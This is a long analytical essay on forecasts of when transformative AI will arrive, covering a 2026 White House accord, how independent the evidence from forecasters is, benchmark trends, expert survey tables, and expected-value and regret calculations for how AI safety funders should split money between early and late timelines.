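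None of this required the White House to change its mind about AGI. An AI that can break into a bank's computers is dangerous in 2026 whether or not AGI arrives by 2030, and a month of testing before release would be useful under any timeline. Someone who thought superintelligence might arrive within Trump's term would probably want to see models during training too, since a company could use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it.

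On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, stresses that it is voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, in which each company promises four things:

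- It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure they don't hack other systems.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator will check it too.
- An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Most of the detail is up to the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common auditor and no agreed way of testing, although they will meet to set standards. The signatories accept only that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

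The accord is poor evidence of Trump's timeline. A president who thought the danger was far away might settle for promises, but so might one who expected superintelligence in 2028 and mainly feared that China would build it first. The accord would lose little value if AI progressed slowly, because companies will still need working controls and honest auditors in 2040. The companies can abandon it at any time, which is a much greater weakness than any mistake about dates.

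The accord's name is more likely to mislead people than its contents. On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The White House justified the change by saying, in a statement quoted by The Western Journal, that the capabilities of existing systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when researchers coined the older term. American officials are now supposed to describe products already on sale with a word that forecasters use for something nobody has built.

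The order gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of super intelligence. If that definition covers current models, it would fulfil Altman's forecast of superintelligence by early 2028 without any technical advance. From now on, American documents that mention super intelligence may be referring to existing models rather than making a forecast.

### How far the agreement extends

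Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that machines now surpass humans in intelligence for the first time. Shrishak and Birhane object that he gave no evidence and endorsed Huang in the same speech. They group his claim with von der Leyen's remark, but his is about the present. He might believe that AI is already smarter than people and still have no view on when it will transform the economy.

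China's published plans are mostly about using AI. In August 2025 its State Council set targets for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets with AI not much better than today's, although many forecasts of AGI fall in the same years. In Slow Burn, the Government Office for Science expects China's existing strategy, together with its energy supply and factories, to work particularly well once competition turns to price. China would therefore have less reason than the American companies to regret a slowdown, though this doesn't show that its leaders expect one.

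The International AI Safety Report, the broadest official assessment, also gives no date for AGI. A panel of experts chaired by Bengio writes it with the backing of about 30 countries. The 2026 edition treats a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible by 2030. Governments that endorse the report have agreed that AGI might come soon, which is a much weaker claim than saying it probably will.

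None of the governments described here has clearly made short timelines its main plan. The UK treats them as one of several scenarios, and so does the Commission, if its answer to the scientists reflects its position better than its president's speech does. In 2025, Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI was imminent, and the administration has since taken precautions without adopting a date for its arrival. China's targets don't depend on when AGI arrives.

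Governments have mostly not joined the industry in betting on AGI between 2027 and 2030. Von der Leyen could lose some credibility if AGI is late, but testing models, auditing companies and keeping part of a budget uncommitted would all still be worthwhile. Governments face a greater risk if the forecasts are right, because a voluntary 30-day review in Washington and a safety unit of about 40 people in Brussels would be a very small share of what they needed.

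## Testing whether the agreement is independent and well supported

Company heads, the largest AI safety funder and several well-known forecasters all think that transformative AI could arrive within a few years. How much their agreement adds as evidence depends on what caused it. They may have looked at the same evidence and drawn the same conclusion, some may have copied others, or the same people and money may be behind several of these views.

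Any of these makes agreement less informative than it looks, and there is a formula for how much less. Suppose that *n* forecasters are equally accurate and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

forecasters whose errors are unrelated. With no correlation, ten forecasters are worth ten. With a correlation of 0.8 they are worth about 1.2, and a thousand of them would be worth hardly any more. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI timelines, so the best anyone can do is look for signs of it.

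One way to test whether the agreement is independent is to trace a claim that names a date back through its sources until you reach a measurement. It helps to note who paid for the measurement and where the people involved used to work. The order of events matters too. Kokotajlo shortened his forecast after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, so he was reacting to evidence. When the European Commission had to justify von der Leyen's date, it named three company heads and Yoshua Bengio, which looks more like copying.

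### Following one chain

The UK Government Office for Science lists its references in *AI Scenarios 2030*, so its evidence can be traced. To show how fast AI is improving, the office uses METR's time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate. These rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is about seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or one every three months. The office cites both METR and Epoch AI for this rise and for early signs that horizons could reach weeks. It also cites Epoch as one of its sources on AI companies' revenue.

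Epoch gets much of its money from Coefficient Giving, which recently renewed its funding with $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four years. Epoch publishes data on AI capabilities and company revenue, both of which helped shorten the timelines of Coefficient's head of AI grantmaking. So a British ministry and an American funder could each consult Epoch, reach similar views, and look like two independent sources to anyone who reads only their conclusions.

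METR's series is used even more widely. The AI Futures Project built forecasts on it, and Anthropic cites it when describing how quickly AI is improving. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) used it to argue that progress has not slowed since *AI 2027* came out. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose panel is one of the main checks on the optimists, asks its panelists to predict METR's next results.

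People also move between these organisations. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, which worked on the British scenarios. He now leads Resolution, which received the largest AI safety grant from Coefficient, the biggest funder. Before joining the institute he worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. But his opinions differ from the companies'. He puts the chance of human extinction at about half, and thinks that companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate before slowing down, since any of them could simply stop.

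Because of these links, a mistake in a few datasets would spread widely. This has already happened on a small scale. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, after people had been citing scores on it for more than a year. In March a correction to METR's method lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR's correction made little difference to anyone's timeline. If horizons double every four months, a 20% correction is less than six weeks of progress. A mistake about the doubling time would matter much more. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, horizons would reach one working year in the summer of 2028 if they doubled every four months, but not until mid-2030 if they doubled every seven.

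None of this shows that the data are wrong or that Coefficient influenced them. Coefficient has also funded the Forecasting Research Institute, the forecasting site Metaculus and AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers. Their median dates for advanced AI range from the early 2030s to 2050, so the funding doesn't seem to have produced a single timeline. Shared evidence seems to explain most of the agreement among people who work on forecasts. Copying is easier to find among politicians and journalists, who mostly don't look at the data.

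In a RAND review of the whole field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the agreement more weight. They describe surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as "multiple independent forecasting approaches", and think the signal is stronger because all of them have moved towards earlier dates. But the methods may have moved together because the same events surprised everyone, in which case their agreement counts the same evidence more than once. In the AI Impacts surveys, the largest jump came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, which is good evidence that the release surprised people. Prediction markets also tend to move after major releases.

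Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms spending the most on AI often make the boldest forecasts, so their spending can't independently confirm those forecasts. A firm might also spend heavily because it fears losing to a rival, even if it doesn't expect AGI soon.

They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This is good advice but hard to follow. Their acknowledgements include Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts they review, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic. They also disclose that AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, which the human researchers then checked and revised.

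### The measurements they share

METR's time horizons are the most influential measurement, but they have nearly reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, it put the model's 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. RAND's review forecast that models would manage week-long projects as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration lasted. A working week is 40 hours, so METR can't yet reliably tell whether models have reached that point.

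The result also depends heavily on how often the model has to succeed. At 80% reliability, the same model's horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, less than a fifth as long. Both figures are for software tasks that a computer can usually mark. The Government Office for Science warned that these figures don't imply the same independence in real-world work, but people often leave out this caveat when they cite the trend.

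Epoch's capabilities index avoids some of these problems by combining results from many tests into a single scale, so one bad test is less likely to make it misleading. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, to 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the 14 that Epoch gives as the trend since September 2024. However, nobody knows what score an AI able to run a company or a laboratory would get, so the index measures how fast AI is improving but not how far it has to go.

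The AI companies' measurements of their own work are closer to what forecasters want to know. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. If accurate, that is more alarming than any test score. But people still supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. Definitions can also shift. In January, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer, while the company's own figure for May was over 80%. Both may be honest counts of different things, but comparing them directly would suggest that automation had declined.

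These internal figures add some independent evidence because they don't come from METR or Epoch. But the people who produce them have the most to gain from impressive results, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements.

They may also help explain why insiders expect more than other experts. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

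The gap between insiders and the public is wider still. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* gives more results from Anthropic's comparison of its staff with the public, in which 91% of the staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Part of the difference probably comes from experience, since 59% of the staff said AI cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. But people who expect little from AI are also unlikely to apply to work at Anthropic. The company could separate these explanations by asking recruits for their timelines on their first day and again a year later. If the answers barely changed, the staff's short timelines would mostly reflect who joins.

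### Forecasts from outside the circle

Larger and more varied groups mostly give later dates.

| Who | When they answered | What they forecast | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April and May 2026 | AGI, strictly defined, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| The same institute's superforecasters | April and May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
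| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | AGI by the site's own, easier test | About 2033 |

The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI very strictly. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that transformed science but was only average as a lawyer would not qualify. The Institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which might be some time after it appeared.

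On the other hand, the date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. If it does arrive this century, the chance that it comes by 2050 is 50%, and multiplying this by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 40%. The overall chance is about 20% by 2039 and doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

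Another answer from this panel is more relevant to transformative AI. The experts rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. On average they gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10. That adds up to a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture within 14 years, though the same experts' median for AGI is 2050. A planner who saw only the median would badly underestimate how likely they think such a large change is by 2040.

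AI Impacts published its survey in September 2026, but the researchers it surveyed answered in December 2024, before most of the progress that has persuaded other forecasters. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at leading venues. About 10% replied, and the final analysis included 1,580 people. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. This makes the survey a better check on insiders' views, but leaves out many people who have seen the newest models.

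The survey's date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply has moved earlier in every round, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. Someone who expects to shorten their timeline next year should shorten it now, so good forecasts should move later about as often as earlier. Four rounds is a short record, but it suggests that researchers have been reacting too slowly to new evidence, and that they would give a date before 2042 if AI Impacts asked them again today.

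A separate reason for caution is that past forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked. Sarma and colleagues mention this pattern but note that the evidence for it is limited. The researchers' date of 2042 fits the pattern, since it was 18 years away when they gave it. In 2016, however, the average researcher thought such machines were 45 years away, so the pattern doesn't explain everything. It could still make the current answer feel safer than the evidence justifies.

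Metaculus users give the earliest date of the groups in the table. Their median was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, and by July it had moved to October 2032. The site has to define AGI by a test whose result it can judge, which makes its version easier to reach than most. Its users may also be unusually interested in technology, and they read the same METR updates as everyone else. Metaculus has a good record on short-term questions, but that is weak evidence that its users can predict an event that has never happened.

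Informal polls can be hard to interpret. In the survey of 103 researchers that Playtech described, 66% thought AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. Yet 52.4% thought AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have held both views. They may think the breakthrough has already happened or is about to, but some probably answered each question without considering the other.

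*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found that all five groups of experts it examined had shortened their estimates. 80,000 Hours considered none of the groups especially reliable, and thought AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion. That is a reasonable summary, and it supports preparing for the possibility of AGI before 2030 more than it supports expecting it.

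### Who has been right so far

The strongest argument for trusting people with short timelines is Benjamin Todd's scoring of forecasts, published in October 2026. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Developments they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

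Here are some of the forecasts he compared with the results.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task AI completes with 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
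| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous unsolved mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026 |

The mathematics result still needs formal validation, which could take years. If it holds up, the researchers' forecast was 28 years too late. The forecast was also strange when they made it, because in the same survey they expected machines to beat people at every task by 2042, 12 years before they expected AI to solve such a problem. Perhaps they thought the problem might be too hard for both machines and people, but it seems likelier that many of them hadn't thought carefully about either date.

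Todd has a stake in the outcome. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He then joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, so he is partly assessing his own work. He admits his mistakes, such as giving only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the one in the last row by the end of 2027. But those mistakes support his original article, so he had little to lose by admitting them.

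He also grades the forecasts against METR's and Epoch's data, which many of the forecasters rely on themselves. Epoch corrected FrontierMath midway through the period, so his forecast of 32% and the later score of 94% may not refer to exactly the same problems. The correction can't explain a difference of 62 points, though, and his revenue comparison doesn't depend on any test.

The claim that "almost everyone" was too slow needs more qualification. Epoch AI checked a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 and found that the median respondent had done fairly well, predicting 40% on FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%, and 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where the result was 72.6%. The only large miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where AI scored 82% against a forecast of 62%. So some groups anticipated AI progress in 2025, and the bigger surprises came in 2026.

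An analyst at Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament, which offered prizes for accuracy, also underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI). One possible reason is that companies improve fastest on whatever people measure. If developers train their models with a test in mind, scores can rise faster than the general ability the test was supposed to represent, and forecasters who were thinking about general ability will underestimate the scores.

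Benchmark results that beat the forecasts support a somewhat earlier date for transformative AI, but how much earlier depends on an untested assumption. For example, in the spring of 2026 the median expert on the institute's panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and expected AGI, if it comes this century, in 2050. If METR's horizons kept doubling every four months, AI would have passed eight hours in about the autumn of 2026, nearly four years early.

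The same benchmark result could lead the expert to either of two revisions. If the expert accepts this mistake but still thinks AGI comes 20 years after the eight-hour mark, the AGI date moves from 2050 to 2046. If the expert instead concludes that all AI progress is faster than expected in the same proportion, the date moves to 2029. The wait for eight-hour tasks was about half a year instead of four years, or one eighth as long, and one eighth of the remaining 20 years is two and a half years.

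Evidence about AI doing real work would be more useful for choosing between 2029 and 2046, and that evidence is mixed. AI revenue has grown faster than the superforecasters expected, and more workers' tasks involve AI. But most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

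## How to calculate the cost of planning for the wrong date

A funder has to set next year's budget without knowing whether transformative AI will arrive closer to 2029 or 2046. Toby Ord argues in *Broad timelines* that this uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is almost here, when only the bluntest responses will still be possible. But the funder can work out what each plan would achieve if AI came early and if it came late, and therefore how much less they would achieve by planning for the wrong date.

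The calculation uses each plan's expected value. For every possible date, this means multiplying the chance that AI arrives then by what the plan would achieve if it did, and then adding up the results.

### A worked example

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that AI comes either early (by 2030) or late (after 2030). The numbers are invented, and 100 is the most that any of the plans could achieve in a given future.

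| Plan | If AI comes early | If AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| All-short: everything goes to work for early arrival | 100 | 30 |
| All-long: everything goes to work for late arrival | 20 | 100 |
| Mixed: half goes to each | 70 | 75 |

Averaging the scores of the first two plans would give 60 and 65. The mixed plan scores higher because the first half of the money goes to the best projects and therefore buys more than half of the benefit.

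If *p* is the chance that AI comes early, the expected values are:

All-short: 100*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 + 70*p*

All-long: 20*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 80*p*

Mixed: 70*p* + 75(1 − *p*) = 75 − 5*p*

The all-short plan beats the mixed plan when 30 + 70*p* is greater than 75 − 5*p*. This simplifies to 75*p* > 45, so *p* must be above 60%. The all-long plan beats the mixed plan when 100 − 80*p* is greater than 75 − 5*p*, which happens when *p* is below one third. Between those two values, the mixed plan is best.

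Getting the probability wrong often does less harm than one might expect. If the funder estimates 70% and chooses the all-short plan, but 40% was the better estimate, the expected loss is 15 points. If the funder estimates 40% and chooses the mixed plan, but 70% was the better estimate, the expected loss is 7.5 points.

The case for mixing depends heavily on diminishing returns. If the mixed plan scored only the plain average, 60 and 65, it would never be the single best choice. All three plans would tie at about 47%, and above or below that, one of the pure plans would score higher. So anyone who recommends mixing for its expected value is also making a claim about how quickly good projects run out.

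Regret is how much less a plan achieves in a given future than the best plan for that future would have. If AI comes early, the regret is 80 for the all-long plan and 30 for the mixed plan. If it comes late, the regret is 70 for the all-short plan and 25 for the mixed plan. The largest regret is therefore 70 for the all-short plan, 80 for the all-long plan and 30 for the mixed plan.

People can calculate regret without agreeing on a probability, which is useful when forecasters' dates differ by decades. But regret is better for seeing how bad a mistake could be than for choosing a plan. A funder who chose the plan with the smallest maximum regret would choose the mixed plan even if early arrival had a one in a thousand chance.

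The hardest number to estimate is the 30, the value of short-timeline work if AI comes late. Cook and Corlouer guessed in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI didn't come until 2050. A plan also leaves behind trained people and working organisations, so it may be worth more than its research alone. But if the right number is 10 instead of 30, the all-short plan is best only above 68%.

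### Whether early arrival deserves extra weight

In the table, success is worth the same in both futures. Many people in AI safety think the same effort does more good if AI comes early. If it does twice as much good, all the numbers in the early column double. The all-short plan is then best if the chance of early arrival is above 43%, and the all-long plan is best only if that chance is below 20%. A funder could therefore sensibly choose the all-short plan even if they thought early arrival slightly less likely than not.

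People usually give three reasons for putting extra weight on early arrival: fewer people would have prepared for it, it would be more dangerous, and a planner who wrongly expected it would have time to change course.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, quantified the lack of preparation in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). Nobody knows how hard it is to make AI safe. It could take a hundred years of work or a million, so he assumed that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success. An extra year of work therefore matters less if the deadline is later, because it adds to a larger total.

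He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. In his model, the value of work on early AI relative to work on late AI is the product of three ratios. Colleagues at the institute guessed at each of them, and these were the median guesses:

- Early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival.
- Work done now would be 1.5 times as well aimed if AI came early, because people can see the near future more clearly.
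- The problem would receive 10 times as much work in total if AI came late.

Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by this estimate work on early AI was about three times as valuable, even though early arrival was much less likely. Guesses for the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion.

The tenfold ratio is also too large for the current debate, which is often about whether AI will arrive in 2029 or 2035. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. If AI safety work grew at that rate from 2026, the total done by the end of 2035 would be 3.4 to 5.8 times the total done by the end of 2029. By this rough calculation, the smaller amount of preparation before an early arrival is still a strong reason to give that scenario extra weight.

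But it's a much weaker reason for anyone whose work brings more people into the field. Cotton-Barratt made a separate calculation for that case. He assumed that work grows exponentially and that a 1% boost today leaves the total 1% higher at every later date, so a late deadline doesn't dilute the boost. Using his colleagues' median guesses, he found that work on late AI was about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth lay between the two calculations.

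Toby Ord had already argued for growth in an essay on when to do different kinds of work. He thought it quite plausible that early research on a specific danger could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, since researchers might easily pick the wrong danger or approach. Recruiting people or finding a better direction might be worth ten times as much if done early. He recommended spending the next decade mainly on these and doing more of the research on specific dangers afterwards. He later added Cotton-Barratt's argument to the essay as a major reason to do some of that research sooner.

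Ord relied on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. Many forecasters now think that date is late, but his advice has held up better, because the decade of recruitment he recommended would have ended in the mid-2020s, just as the field needed people.

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo asked an online forum, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* He suggested that if the early arrival of AI was more neglected, he should perhaps act as if timelines were short. He said he and his colleagues were very unsure which considerations mattered most.

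Forethought expects faster progress to make an AI takeover more likely, because people would have less time to use weaker AI they trust to keep stronger AI in check. This greater danger increases leverage only if people can reduce it.

Cook and Corlouer drew the chance of success as an S-shaped curve. The benefit of a little more preparation is proportional to the chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure, so it is greatest when the two are about equally likely. Suppose success is 50% likely if AI comes early and 90% likely if it comes late. The products are 0.25 and 0.09, so extra preparation helps nearly three times as much in the early case. But if success is 2% likely early and 40% likely late, extra preparation helps about twelve times as much in the late case. Someone who thinks early arrival almost certainly means disaster therefore has a reason to prepare for late arrival.

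Forethought also gives a reason to doubt that AI would be more dangerous if it arrived early. Today's AI picks up a good understanding of human values by learning from human writing, which may make it unusually easy to align. If AI takes until 2045, it may come from a different method without that advantage.

Being able to change course later has a large effect on which plan is best. Suppose that in 2031, when AI hasn't arrived, every planner switches to work for late arrival and makes up half of the shortfall. The all-short plan then scores 65 in the late case instead of 30, and the mixed plan scores 87.5 instead of 75. The all-short plan is now best when the probability of early arrival is above 43%, and the all-long plan only when it is below 20%. These thresholds are the same as when leverage doubled, because only the gaps between the plans' scores affect the choice, and halving the gaps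 in the late case has the same effect as doubling them in the early case.

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, agrees that moving from short-timeline work to long-timeline work is easier than the reverse, but makes an exception for work such as community building, which takes years and can't be rushed. A funder can redirect money in a week, but doing so in 2031 won't make up for the years lost on a project that needed to begin in 2026.

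A slow project also loses less of its value than people tend to think. Ord used to believe he had no time to write another book, since a book needs about five years to have much effect. He then noticed that he gave transformative AI only a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book kept 80% of its expected value. It would only have to be 25% better than a quick alternative to remain his best option. For someone who put that chance at 1 in 2, the book would have to be twice as good as the alternative.

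### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer extended the calculation from which projects to fund to how quickly to spend. They imagined a single funder who controls all AI safety funding and wants AGI to go well. For each year, they multiplied the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance that it goes well given what the funder has bought by that point, with a small discount for other catastrophes. They added up the results for all years and searched for the spending schedule with the highest total.

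If making AI safe is of medium difficulty, the best spending rate for the rest of the 2020s averaged about 30% of the funder's capital a year with a median AGI date of 2030, about 12% with a median of 2040, and 10% with a median of 2050. The real community was estimated to be spending at most 3%. The best schedule did 39% better than spending a steady 4% a year under the 2030 median, but only 12% better under the 2050 median. So in the model, spending too slowly is a worse mistake when AGI is near than when it is far off.

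They rarely found a case for saving money for a late arrival when a funder expects AGI soon. They found some cases for spending fast even when a funder expects AGI around 2050, mainly when the funder needs influence over AI companies and that influence fades quickly or becomes much more expensive. They guessed that influence loses half its value in under three years.

These results depend on about 40 inputs, and Cook admitted spending five minutes on some of them. He also counted $32.3 billion of wealth in the effective altruism community. Sam Bankman-Fried held $17 billion of that, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. Funders who save for a late date have to consider that they may lose the money before they can spend it, regardless of when AI arrives.

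### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's January 2026 note, which Cotton-Barratt commented on in draft, questions whether there is more leverage if AI arrives early. It covers three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 case, progress after that point is very fast and comes mainly from better software. Most governments and industries have barely adopted AI, and no binding international agreements cover it. The AI safety community is rich from its investments in AI companies but has little time to spend the money.

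By 2035, AI at least as good as today's will have had a decade to spread through the economy, possibly with a slump along the way. Institutions will be more used to it, and the final acceleration will probably be slower. By 2045, the safety community will have had twenty more years to understand the problem, and it may be able to put large numbers of human-level AIs to work on safety before anything smarter exists.

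Forethought mainly argues that preventing an AI takeover is only worth as much as the future it saves. If people avoid a takeover in 2027 but a handful of them then seize permanent control of the world, the effort has achieved much less than it could have. To compare the dates, two people whom Forethought calls Mia and Will each estimated four probabilities and multiplied them. Each row assumes that AI hasn't taken over and that the rows above it went well.

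| Chance of (Mia / Will) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Good enough values among those with power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or compromise | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
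| Value of the future, as Forethought reports it | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Mia's first figure shows how this works. For 2027, Mia put the chance of the United States gaining an overwhelming lead at 85%, and the chance of that lead resulting in a coup or something similar at 22%. For China, the two figures were 10% and 50%. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives about a 24% chance that a tiny group ends up in control, and so a 76% chance that this doesn't happen. Mia thought China was as likely as not to gain such a lead by 2045, which is the main reason the future looks worse again at that date.

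Mia and Will disagree about the value of the future by a factor of three to five, depending on when AI comes, mostly because Will is much more pessimistic about people's values. But both think the future is worth more if AI comes in 2035 than in 2027, 29% more according to Mia and 54% more according to Will. Forethought rounds this to 30% to 50%.

Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case. This threshold doesn't account for how likely each date is. Forethought thinks researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet it, because skilled people would be scarce in 2027 and there would be no time to train more.

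Funders are less likely to benefit from planning for 2027, because their money can grow while they wait. At the 8.5% a year that Cook and Corlouer assumed for the long run, a dollar nearly doubles between 2027 and 2035. To be worthwhile, a dollar spent on the 2027 case would then have to reduce the risk about 2.5 to 3 times as much as a dollar spent on the 2035 case. Forethought also expects funders to have more good ways to spend money by 2035, including paying for AI workers instead of human ones. It therefore advises them to concentrate on dates nearer 2035.

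Some people work on making the future better if AI doesn't take over, for example by preventing coups. Forethought tentatively recommends that they focus on timelines of ten years or more, because their work is only useful if humanity keeps control, which it thinks is more likely if timelines are longer.

Modest changes to the estimates would change the result. If Mia had put the last two probabilities for 2035 at 57% and 48% instead of 65% and 55%, the advantage over 2027 would have vanished. The last column also seems to contain an error, since Mia's four probabilities multiply to about 0.16 instead of 0.14. Correcting it makes 2035 about 75% better than 2045 on Mia's numbers, rather than the 93% given in the note, but doesn't affect the comparison with 2027.

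Forethought admits that it could easily have put 2027 ahead if it had made its estimates on a different day. I think the note shows that people comparing dates have to consider what kind of future they would be saving. But the 30% to 50% figure should carry little weight in a budget, because it is small compared with the uncertainty about how much work each case will receive.

### Which mistake is worse

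In the example, the all-long plan has the larger maximum regret, 80 against 70, but expected regret also depends on how likely early arrival is. At a 30% chance of early arrival, the all-short plan has an expected regret of 0.7 × 70 = 49, and the all-long plan 0.3 × 80 = 24. At a 50% chance, expected regret is 35 for the all-short plan and 40 for the all-long plan.

Open Philanthropy's 2020 forecast of around 2050 is an example of the opposite mistake, planning for too late a date, although its grants did less damage than that date might suggest. Someone who wrongly plans for 2028 learns of the mistake in 2029 and can recover part of the loss, while someone who wrongly plans for 2050 may learn of it too late to fix it. That difference is a good reason to give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, provided the plan leaves enough money and people to start again.

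How much more weight to give early arrival depends on what everyone else is working on. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought too few people were working on early arrival, partly because they were afraid of looking silly. When someone gives an event a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, the chance looks like zero in hindsight. By 2026 Ord saw many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones, although he thinks the world at large still does too little to prepare for early arrival. He suspects that AI safety specialists have slipped into betting on early arrival. If they have, diminishing returns are now a reason to give late arrival more of their effort.

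### When everyone chooses the same plan

A funder who decides alone can do this calculation correctly and still contribute to a bad result. Suppose ten funders have $100 million each and all split it equally between work for early arrival and work for late arrival, so each case gets $500 million. All ten then come to believe that early arrival is 65% likely. If success is worth the same in both cases, and each doubling of the money for a case buys the same benefit, the best split for the whole field is $650 million for early arrival and $350 million for late.

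Each funder correctly concludes from the existing split that another dollar for early arrival would do nearly twice as much good as one for late arrival. So each moves its remaining $50 million to early arrival. The first three to move bring the field to the best split, and every move after that makes things worse. If all ten decide in the same month, nobody is left working on late arrival.

This problem can't arise in Cook and Corlouer's model, because a single funder controls all the money and would stop at the right point. Real funders read the same forecasts and measurements, so they are likely to change their minds at about the same time. If the 65% is wrong, they will all be wrong in the same direction. A funder about to switch also has little way of telling whether it would be the third or the tenth, because it is hard to see all the work under way.

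## Loss of credibility and political backlash

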